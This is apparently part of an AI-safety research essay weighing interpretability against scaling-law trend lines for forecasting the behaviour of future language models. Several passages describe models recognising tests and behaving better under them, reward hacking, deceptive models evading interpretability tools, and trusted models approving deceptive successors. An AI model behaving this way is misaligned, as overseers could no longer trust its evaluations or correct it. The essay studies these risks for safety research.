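Developers could also avoid some of the prediction problem by requiring every model to have a structure they understand. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

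They first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then inserted a module between the main body of the network and its output, and trained the network to express its predictions through concepts. The score for each possible token is an exact sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

A user can therefore see how much each labelled concept contributed to a word, and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

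Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models and diffusion models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. The module made the models slightly worse, but this effect didn't grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

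They also used small models to predict how well the 8-billion-parameter model would perform and how interpretable it would be. Three of the four measures of interpretability came out close to the forecast, and the loss was within 0.11 nats of it, an error of about 12% in perplexity. The general pattern held for two quite different types of model.

Only the last step, from concepts to words, carries over to a successor by construction. The main body of the network still sets how active each concept is, and the module doesn't show how. A model could plan something in the main body and then express it through ordinary concepts, like the AI in Soares's story that scheduled its requests for a particular weekday. The labels also come from existing documents, so a way of thinking that no human has written about would probably end up among the unlabelled concepts or in the remainder.

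Weight-sparse models are more tightly constrained, because the whole network has to use few connections, but they are far smaller. Nobody has yet shown that a model can be interpretable throughout and compete with the best models.

### New recipes

A theory of training can help with future models only if it still applies when training methods change, and they change constantly. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time.

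Small experiments with a new recipe can also mislead. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale. Someone who had compared the two only in small models would have underestimated how much the change mattered in larger ones.

A theory of training could cover new recipes if it took the recipe as an input, much as engineers put different wings into the same equations. Some evidence suggests this is possible for networks. The equation for the two-weight network still gives the right answer when someone removes a layer. Olsson and colleagues correctly predicted that smeared keys would let one-layer models learn from context. According to Simon and colleagues, theory already helps developers choose settings on a small model and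 transfer them to a large one.

In all these cases, researchers changed something their theory already included. A theory faces a harder test when developers introduce a new kind of element, such as the recent emphasis on reinforcement learning. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, the property developers predict best, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is also harder to predict for a more basic reason, which is that the model learns from its own attempts. In pretraining, developers fix the data in advance, so a theorist can study it before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the theorist has to predict what the model will do in order to know what data it will learn from next. Small errors in these predictions could build up over a long run.

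Wang and colleagues found some evidence that results from one training method don't always hold for another. When they fine-tuned models on written examples of bad advice, earlier safety training made little difference to how misaligned the models became. When they rewarded bad advice with reinforcement learning, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. A forecast of the reinforcement learning results based on the fine-tuning results would have been wrong. The two experiments used different models, however, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference.

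Even a good theory would only provide conditional claims, such as "if developers use this recipe, the model will have this property". Nobody knows the recipe for a model three generations ahead, so the theory couldn't yet be applied to it. Developers could address this by committing to use only recipes within the range where the theory has proved accurate. Before relying on the theory for a new recipe, they would test it at small scale and then at larger scales, so they wouldn't have to predict which recipes people will invent.

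Keeping the same training recipe would be expensive. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer who kept the same recipe would need about six times as much computation as a rival to build an equally capable model after one year, and 36 times as much after two. A company could probably wait a few months for theorists to catch up with a new method, but waiting several years would be very hard unless its competitors agreed to wait too.

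## Mechanistic explanation compared with trend lines

Developers can make claims about models they haven't built without waiting for a theory of training. They measure the models they have, fit a trend line to the results and extend it. This requires no knowledge of what happens inside a network. A mechanistic explanation is useful for this purpose only if it predicts something the trend line misses or gives us a better reason to trust the trend line.

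### A loss curve with numbers

The best-known trend lines predict pretraining loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted this one to results from several hundred language models:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more data.

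In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt part of the data from a published chart. They found that the original constants fitted it badly, partly because the program searching for the best fit had stopped too early. Their corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies both sets of constants to three models, with computation increasing about 100-fold from each row to the next.

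| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, corrected fit | Loss, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 1.90 |

Under the corrected fit, the first step makes the correct next token about one and a half times as probable on average, and the second raises that probability by about another fifth. The two fits agree on the smallest model and diverge for larger ones. The small gap at the bottom means that, under the corrected fit, a developer would need about 20 times as much computation to reach the loss that the original fit predicts.

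Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that this problem is common. They took four sets of training results from earlier work, fitted the same kind of curve to each by the standard procedure, and looked for other constants that matched the results at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. This is partly because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

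A long extrapolation can still be accurate. Will Held and the Marin Community, who developed the models described in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, titled their 2026 report *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. If data from small models are consistent with very different forecasts, a success like this also depends on choosing the recipe and the form of the curve well.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out most of what safety researchers want to know. Loss is an average over ordinary text, and by the earlier calculation from the quantisation model, a new skill might lower the avoidable part of the loss by only one part in 12 million. The scaling law also covers only pretraining, not what reinforcement learning adds afterward.

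### From loss to abilities

Developers would like to use loss to predict scores on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

The hardest case is an ability that no existing model has, because all the scores are at the level of chance and there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way around this. When they fine-tuned small models on a task, the ability appeared at a higher pretraining loss than usual, meaning in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further in that direction. Their "emergence law" describes the movement:

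1. A model scores at a fixed baseline until its loss falls below a threshold, after which its score rises in a straight line.
2. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *d*, as *k* × (log *d*)^*a* + *c*, where *k*, *a* and *c* come from fitting the law to many fine-tuned models.
3. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, the researchers reduce *d* to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

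Snell and colleagues fitted the law to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. On a broad knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict the threshold successfully from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, but the other two tasks required models trained with about half.

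A tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly loose. On the corrected loss curve above, a 10-billion-parameter model would need almost nine times as much computation to lower its loss by that much. The comparison is rough because the models are different, and most of the actual errors were well below the tolerance. Still, a prediction could pass this test even if its error, converted to computation, were larger than the fourfold lead.

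The law also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Snell and colleagues found this held for models of different sizes trained on the same data, but when the developers changed the data, the ability appeared at a different point and the researchers had to refit the law. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a fourfold lead equals about nine months. But that reduction comes from changes to the training recipe, and those changes could make the law fail.

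### Rare outputs and future releases

A developer can also use a trend line to forecast how the same model will behave when far more people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a query that seems harmless in a test may still have a small probability, *p*, of producing a harmful answer. They convert each query's probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against how rare it is for a query to score that high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries.

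Suppose one query in ten has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in a thousand has at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The line then predicts that one query in 100,000 has at least a 1-in-460 chance. A test with a thousand queries might well show no harmful answers, even though a service with millions of users would produce them regularly.

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk that models would give dangerous chemical and biological information or make power-seeking choices, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

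In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that the line must stay straight beyond the tested range, and that the test must include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They could reduce the error by fine-tuning a model so that its failures followed the line, but a forecaster who sees only common inputs cannot predict failures on rare ones if the two are unrelated.

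A model's outputs on common inputs may not reveal a mechanism that only rare inputs activate. A mechanistic explanation also draws on the weights, so in principle it could reveal such a mechanism. This is the best argument for preferring mechanistic explanations to trend lines, but it requires a more complete explanation than anyone has achieved for a large model.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast misbehaviour in new OpenAI models. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

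For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a kind of cheating. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behave, and a better explanation of how the network works wouldn't remove those errors.

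| Forecast | How far it reaches | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Loss law | Larger models and more data | Architecture, type of data and training method |
| Snell and colleagues | Up to about four times the computation | The recipe, and the link between loss and ability |
| Jones and colleagues | Up to about a thousand times as many queries | The model, the mix of queries and the shape of the line |
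| Williams and colleagues | The next release, once it exists | What users ask and how tools respond |

Everything in the last column amounts to a claim that whatever produces the behaviour won't change in a way that matters. These are the persistence and no-new-mechanism premises again, without any description of the mechanisms. One advantage of a trend line is that it doesn't need the completeness premise in the same form. The measurements include the effects of any mechanism that was active when they were taken, even if researchers have overlooked it.

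### Two misleading scores

A mechanism inside a model can change the measurements on which a trend line is based. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misalignment score had fallen to 0% but rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Extending the trend in the original scores would have predicted good behaviour from the next model too.

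Before this experiment, the 0% could equally have meant that the model had become better behaved or that it had become better at noticing tests. More tests of the same kind could not have shown which. The 8% is not necessarily the rate in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to tempt the model and the suppression may have been incomplete or had other effects.

Behavioural methods can address part of this problem. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models suspected they were being tested about as often as they did in real conversations, and much less often than in traditional tests. But real conversations rarely give a model a chance to escape oversight, so developers would still have to construct those situations, and the model might recognise them as tests.

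A test score can also understate what a model can do. Leading models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

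A straight line through scores near zero would have predicted more scores near zero. A forecaster could have done better by plotting the odds of a correct answer on a logarithmic scale. If progress had been steady on that scale, a model starting at 1% would have reached 10% by about July. But in March nobody knew how steep the line would be, and it is easy to choose a scale once the results are known. The dispute over emergent abilities centered on a similar choice of measure. An explanation of the March models wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because a forecaster would still have needed to predict what several months of new training would add.

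### What an explanation can add to a curve

The loss law is one curve that an explanation could improve. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) attributes it to superposition. In a space with *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/*m*, so doubling a model's width halves the interference between features. If interference is the main source of loss, loss should fall roughly as 1/*m*.

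The explanation also predicts when the pattern should break. With strong superposition, loss follows a power law almost regardless of how common different features are. With weak superposition, it does so only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. A developer who believed this would worry about a new architecture with less superposition, or about new data with unusual feature frequencies. A developer who had only the curve would have no particular reason to worry about either change.

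An explanation can also account for jumps in capability that don't show in a smooth loss curve. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed five small Pythia models of different sizes, with ten versions of each that differed only in their random seed. On a task that required copying a pattern, some of the smallest models never succeeded, and the others learned it abruptly at widely varying times. All ten versions of each of the two largest models succeeded, usually earlier.

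Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads learning which tokens to attend to. They took the attention patterns from a snapshot just after a jump and inserted them into the previous snapshot, which could then do most of the task. This suggests that the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention pattern. It also suggests which changes to how models are built would matter. On one artificial task, an architecture that replaces attention with a different way of combining tokens learned the correct pattern about ten times as efficiently as a transformer. A curve fitted only to transformers of different sizes couldn't have predicted this difference.

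These are good reasons to want an explanation, but only if it is correct, and fitting an existing curve is weak evidence that it is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the superposition account predicts an exponent of 1 for model width and that measurements on open language models give about 0.91. The quantisation model also produces a power law, but from a quite different mechanism. Both accounts can fit the same falling curve, but they imply different ways of changing it. To choose between them, researchers would have to change the width or the feature frequencies and check which account predicts the result. Until someone does that, an explanation chosen because it fits the curve gives little extra reason to extend the curve.

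Baherwani and colleagues likewise identified the important heads after each ability had appeared. Their intervention is good evidence about the cause, but a developer who wanted a warning would have had to know beforehand which heads to watch.

### A direct contest

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) directly compared a mechanistic explanation with a loss curve as ways to predict when induction would emerge. Induction depends on the two-head circuit that Olsson and colleagues described. If their account is right, the first head, which looks back at the previous token, should form before the ability appears, and so should serve as a warning.

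Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models formed their first head in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a correlation of 0.977. The best rule based on training loss had the same correlation. However, the head gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the time to emergence, while the loss gave 50 because it changed only when the ability was already emerging.

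The forecasts also did well when Howe fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. Most studies of early warnings do not include this kind of test.

Howe then tested the rule in conditions meant to make it fail. In a new language, remembering the previous token was useful even without induction, and in ten of the runs the training or architecture made induction impossible. The first head still formed in all ten, and the rule gave a false alarm each time because it relied on only half of the mechanism. When Howe added an early change in the model's behaviour as a second requirement, the false alarms disappeared. A partial explanation can therefore be worse than none if it makes people confident in the wrong signal. Barez and colleagues also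 warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

The timing part of the forecast also came from a trend line, although Howe used the mechanistic explanation to choose what to measure. The forecast assumed a fixed delay of 975 steps, but the delay more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate. A better rule was that induction would appear at about 1.19 times the number of steps the warning took to appear. This held in all five runs of a further test, but nobody knows why the ratio is 1.19.

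### Forecasts for more capable models

Howe's result clearly improves on the loss curve, but it concerns a small model later in its own training, an ability researchers had studied for years, and networks simple enough to train many times. The bracket-counting explanation also predicted failures that a curve based on shorter lists would probably have missed, but those failures weren't in a more capable model either. No published mechanistic explanation of one model appears to have predicted the behaviour of a substantially more capable one better than a good trend line did.

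Trend lines have a longer record than mechanistic explanations of predicting the behavior of larger models. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast some abilities using models trained with a thousandth of the computation, although the smaller models already had those abilities to some degree. The record is strongest for averages and common skills, and it provides little evidence about rare sabotage. Researchers have put much more effort into forecasting scores from curves than from mechanisms, so the lack of a successful mechanistic forecast doesn't show that one is impossible.

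A fair comparison would have two teams forecast the same behaviour of a larger model before developers train it. One team would see only the smaller models' measured behaviour, and the other would also have an explanation of how those models work. Each team would state what it expects, how likely that is and which changes to the training recipe would invalidate the forecast. The most useful cases would be those where the teams disagree, since an explanation that always leads to the same forecast as the trend line wouldn't improve on it.

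False alarms would be harder to measure for leading models. Howe could train dozens of networks on a single graphics card, including some that could never acquire the ability. A company usually trains a leading model once, so it would have to estimate the false-alarm rate from smaller models and assume the rate stays the same at larger scale.

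## Examining each new model instead of predicting it

Researchers can use trend lines and mechanistic explanations of older models to forecast what a new model will do. Developers could instead train the new model, keep it isolated, and examine its internals before anyone uses it. If they did the same for every later model, researchers would never have to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet.

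### Findings and methods

The case for examining each new model depends on the difference between findings and methods. A finding is a fact about a particular network, for example that a certain attention head in a Pythia model copies names. A method is a procedure for producing findings, such as training a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can use the same method on each new model without assuming that findings about one model hold for the next.

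Methods have transferred between models more easily than findings. Researchers could rerun the same search at each point in Pythia's training to find whichever heads copied names at that point. The proof strategies from Gross and colleagues worked on all 151 Max-of-K networks.

Developers who examine every new model no longer need the persistence and no-new-mechanism premises, because both compare an old model with a new one. They still need the completeness and combination premises, applied to the new model. They must also assume their methods work as well on the new model as on the models where researchers tested them.

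In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains that he saw little point in slowing AI down in 2023 because studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative. But if three years were enough to make the 2023 models seem so uninformative, findings from today's models could become outdated just as quickly.

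### Amodei's brain scan

Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that he hopes for something like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie, power-seeking, and weaknesses that let users trick it. Like doctors using MRI, developers would scan the model, treat any problem with further training, and scan again to see whether the treatment was working.

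Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, Amodei predicted with strong confidence that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

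Some of his optimism came from a trial in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But it believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so it had probably found at most 3% of them.

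With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detection rate that would meet the goal, though on a generous reading it has until the end of that year. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Nobody has a complete list of model problems, so it is hard to know what would count as detecting most of them.

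Even a scan that met the goal could leave us well short of 99.9% confidence. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and the scan finds 90% of these problems and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 1.1% chance of a serious hidden problem. To reduce that to 0.1%, the scan would have to find about 99.1% of them.

### Eight questions about a model

How good the tools need to be depends on what researchers want to learn with them. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, ranked eight kinds of transparency. As questions, and roughly from easiest to hardest, they are:

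1. What do the individual parts of a trained model do?
2. How and why did those parts form during training?
3. Do the tools still give correct answers about individual parts if developers train the model on the tools' output?
4. Does a particular structure exist anywhere in the model, if the model isn't trying to hide it?
5. How and why did that structure form?
6. Can developers use the tools during training to keep that structure out?
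7. Can researchers detect deception as it develops in a model that is trying to evade them?
8. Can they train the deception away?

The first three questions concern what Hubinger calls best-case transparency, in which researchers choose a part of the model and explain it. The rest require worst-case transparency, because their answers have to cover the whole model. Hubinger calls a model deceptive only if it behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is playing along with it, so the ability to lie is not enough.

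Most of the successes described so far answer the first two questions. The sparse circuits for closing strings explain chosen parts of a model, and Hubinger cites the work on induction heads as progress on how parts form.

This ranking exposes a problem with examining finished models. Tools that work only on non-deceptive models could find nothing wrong with a deceptive one. Developers would have to know that a model wasn't deceptive before they could trust the tools, but that is one of the main things they want to use the tools to find out. Hubinger expects deceptive models to have simple ways to evade detection. For example, a model could decide to act aligned until something very strange happens and only then reconsider, without knowing anything about how its weights encode its thoughts.

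Hubinger proposes checking for something that deception requires, such as long-range planning. A model that plans only a very short way ahead might be unable to deceive its trainers for a later benefit. If developers could reliably keep long-range planning out of a model while it was still non-deceptive, they wouldn't have to catch a deceptive model. The argument fails if a model can deceive without planning far ahead. Hubinger notes that a short-sighted model might cooperate with future versions of itself and so act like one that plans far ahead. Developers may also be reluctant to give up long-range planning, since much of an AI agent's usefulness depends on it.

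He also suspects that developers can realistically understand a deceptive model only if they follow its training closely enough to see it planning how to evade the tools. If so, they should start examining a new model long before it is finished.

One reader pointed out that the ranking leaves out changes in the models. Researchers could probably answer the sixth question fairly soon for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but the answer might not help them with language models. Similarly, tools that worked on transformers might not work on whatever architecture replaces them.

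### Testing the developer's understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger proposed testing not only the model but also how well its developer understands what sort of model it is and why training produced it. The more capable the model was on ordinary behavioural tests, the better the developer would have to understand it.

Hubinger accepts behavioural tests for capability because a model can't easily hide an ability that developers are training it to show. Each poor answer raises the loss, and training pushes the model to do better. A deceptive model that acts aligned already has a low loss, so training does not correct the deception. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he again argues that evaluators can probably judge capabilities from behaviour but will need some understanding of the model's mechanism to judge alignment.

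He sets two conditions for a test of understanding. It shouldn't require any particular research method, so developers could rely on something other than mechanistic interpretability. And passing it should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Hubinger knew of no test that met both conditions, and considered several candidates:

- **Causal scrubbing.** A developer could pass by claiming that the entire model matters for every behaviour, since random swaps can't do any damage if the explanation allows none. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, were trying to prevent this by penalising larger explanations.
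- **Auditing games.** Trials with planted flaws measure how good the tools are across many models. They don't measure how well a developer understands the model it is about to release.
- **Prediction.** A developer could predict a model's behaviour on new tasks by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either. Good predictions on testable tasks also needn't carry over to situations that nobody can test. A model might, for instance, misbehave only when it sees the factors of a number that the testers can't factor.

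In later comments, Hubinger suggested asking developers to fix a failure only by removing training data. A developer who can do that must know something about what the model learned from each example, whereas almost anyone can suppress a failure by adding examples of good behaviour. But removing data would mean retraining the model, which is too expensive for the largest models. He also suggested requiring developers to explain every past failure. This test is practical, but it works only as long as people can recover from the failures.

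Hubinger wants any such test to give worst-case guarantees that aren't tied to a narrow set of inputs, because an average-case test would have the same weakness as behavioural testing.

### Small steps

Developers could make each examination easier by increasing capability gradually:

1. They examine a model until they have good reason to trust it.
2. They train a slightly more capable successor and keep it isolated.
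3. They examine the successor with their tools and with help from the trusted model.
4. If the successor passes, it becomes the new trusted model, and they repeat the process.

At each step, the methods only have to work slightly beyond the level where researchers last checked them. The trusted model could also do far more of the work than people could, such as reading millions of feature descriptions. Its abilities would grow along with those of the models it examines.

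But the chances of error add up. If each examination has a probability ε of approving a dangerous model, and the errors are independent, then over *n* steps

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*

| Chance of error per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

To keep the total at 0.1% over 50 steps, developers would need an error rate of about one in 50,000 per step.

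Smaller steps reduce the total chance of error only if they make each examination much more reliable. Ten steps with a 2% chance of error each give a total of about 18%. If developers instead take twenty steps of half the size, the total falls to about 10% if the chance of error per step is 0.5%, but stays at about 18% if it is 1%. If the chance per step falls only to 1.5%, perhaps because most errors come from a blind spot in the tools unrelated to step size, the total rises to about 26%.

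The errors probably won't be independent. If the tools all miss the same kind of problem and no model ever has it, the total could be much lower than the formula suggests. But one mistake could make all the later examinations unreliable, because a deceptive model that developers wrongly trusted could approve an equally deceptive successor. This is why Olah wants a separate reason to trust any AI that checks another. Developers could keep using an older model they trust more, but it would fall further behind the models it had to examine.

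It is also hard to know whether a step is small, because a modest improvement in average scores could include a large change in one dangerous ability, as the earlier examples of new mechanisms suggest.

### What developers do now

Developers already use some internal evidence when they assess a new model, and they publish much of it in system cards, which describe how they tested the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript. A judge model then scored, from 1 to 10, how far Mythos internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant the interpretability readings linked this recognition to something Mythos chose to do.

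*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic applied the same method to each model, without assuming that findings from one would hold for another. But the comparison depends on the method working equally well on all four. If the tools work better on Mythos 5.2 than on its predecessors, they could account for part of the rise.

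The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers can estimate this by suppressing the recognition and repeating the tests, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. Without such an estimate, the 43% is a reason to trust the behavioural tests less, but we can't tell how much less.

Anthropic still extrapolates from earlier models as well as examining new ones. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to think that its models don't have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One is the company's alignment assessment of the models themselves. The others are its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, and the training processes it used for these models. One limitation the report lists is that relevant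 capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

These assessments come in small steps too. The cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 appeared about ten weeks apart, so ten such steps would take about two years. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's judgements about whether each model crosses a risk threshold are ultimately based on "vibes", though most of the resulting decisions are good. He agrees that the latest improvement relevant to biological weapons probably wasn't dangerous, but he isn't convinced that Anthropic will foresee a sudden change by judging one modest improvement after another.

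In November 2026 Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security first, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong.

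As a second, experimental measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. The wait also gives researchers two weeks to examine a model before it influences its successor. That is very little time compared with past work, since DeepMind researchers once spent months studying how Chinchilla did a single task. Under Hubinger's proposal, developers would instead wait until they understood the model, however long that took.

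Amodei has suggested that a law might start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

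### Before the model exists

Researchers can't examine a model until someone has trained it, so examination can't help a developer decide whether to start training. By the time the results arrive, the developer has paid for the training and has a strong reason to use the model. Thieves may also steal the weights, and an AI agent can take harmful actions while still in training.

Instead of predicting what a new model will be like, developers can examine snapshots during its training and stop if they find something alarming. A partly trained model in a secure environment is also much less dangerous than a finished one with millions of users. This approach seems right for decisions about release, but it doesn't help a government writing a law about models two generations ahead, or anyone else who needs to know now what such models will be like.

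Examining each new model still requires some extrapolation. Researchers have the advantage of studying the model's own weights rather than a predecessor's, but they have to infer from safe inputs what the model would do on dangerous ones.

### Checking the tools

A more serious difficulty is that the claim "our tools work on the new model" also concerns an untested level of capability. If researchers justify it by saying that the tools worked on the previous model, they are extrapolating again, this time about the tools rather than the mechanisms.

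Researchers could instead check the tools on the new model by planting flaws in copies of it and seeing how many the tools find, as in the trial Amodei describes. This is a good reply because they could repeat the check for every model. But reaching a high standard would take many trials. If the tools found all of 20 planted flaws, researchers could be 95% confident only that the tools miss fewer than about 14% of such flaws. To be equally confident that the tools miss fewer than one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

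Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. If a model became deceptive on its own during training, it might have learned to hide this in ways researchers wouldn't think to imitate. Hubinger compares the problem to lie detectors, which he thinks people could learn to beat by reasoning about how they work. The check is therefore most convincing for problems the model isn't trying to conceal, such as a bias it picked up by accident. For deception, researchers still have to assume that the flaws they planted resemble those that would arise naturally.

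Recent models are also becoming harder to oversee. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

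Much of this evidence concerns monitors that read a model's actions and written reasoning, so it partly supports building better internal tools, especially as models do more reasoning without writing it down. But researchers also use the written reasoning to check whether their internal readings make sense, and they would lose that check if models stopped writing it down. The evidence also casts doubt on the assumption that each examination is as reliable as the last. If the chance of error starts at one in a thousand and grows by half at each step, the chance of at least one error in ten steps is about 11%, compared with 1% if the chance at each step stays the same.

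### Persuading other people

Even if the tools work and researchers find that a model is dangerous, they would still have to convince the people who can stop its release. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to be enough alone. For example, a tool might read a model's activations and predict that a proposed action will have terrible consequences, but nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Executives probably wouldn't withdraw a profitable product on that basis, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support. To justify a costly response, the evidence would have to lead to some behaviour that people can recognise as bad.

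Anthropic's own ratings fit this view. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and those incidents are evidence about behaviour.

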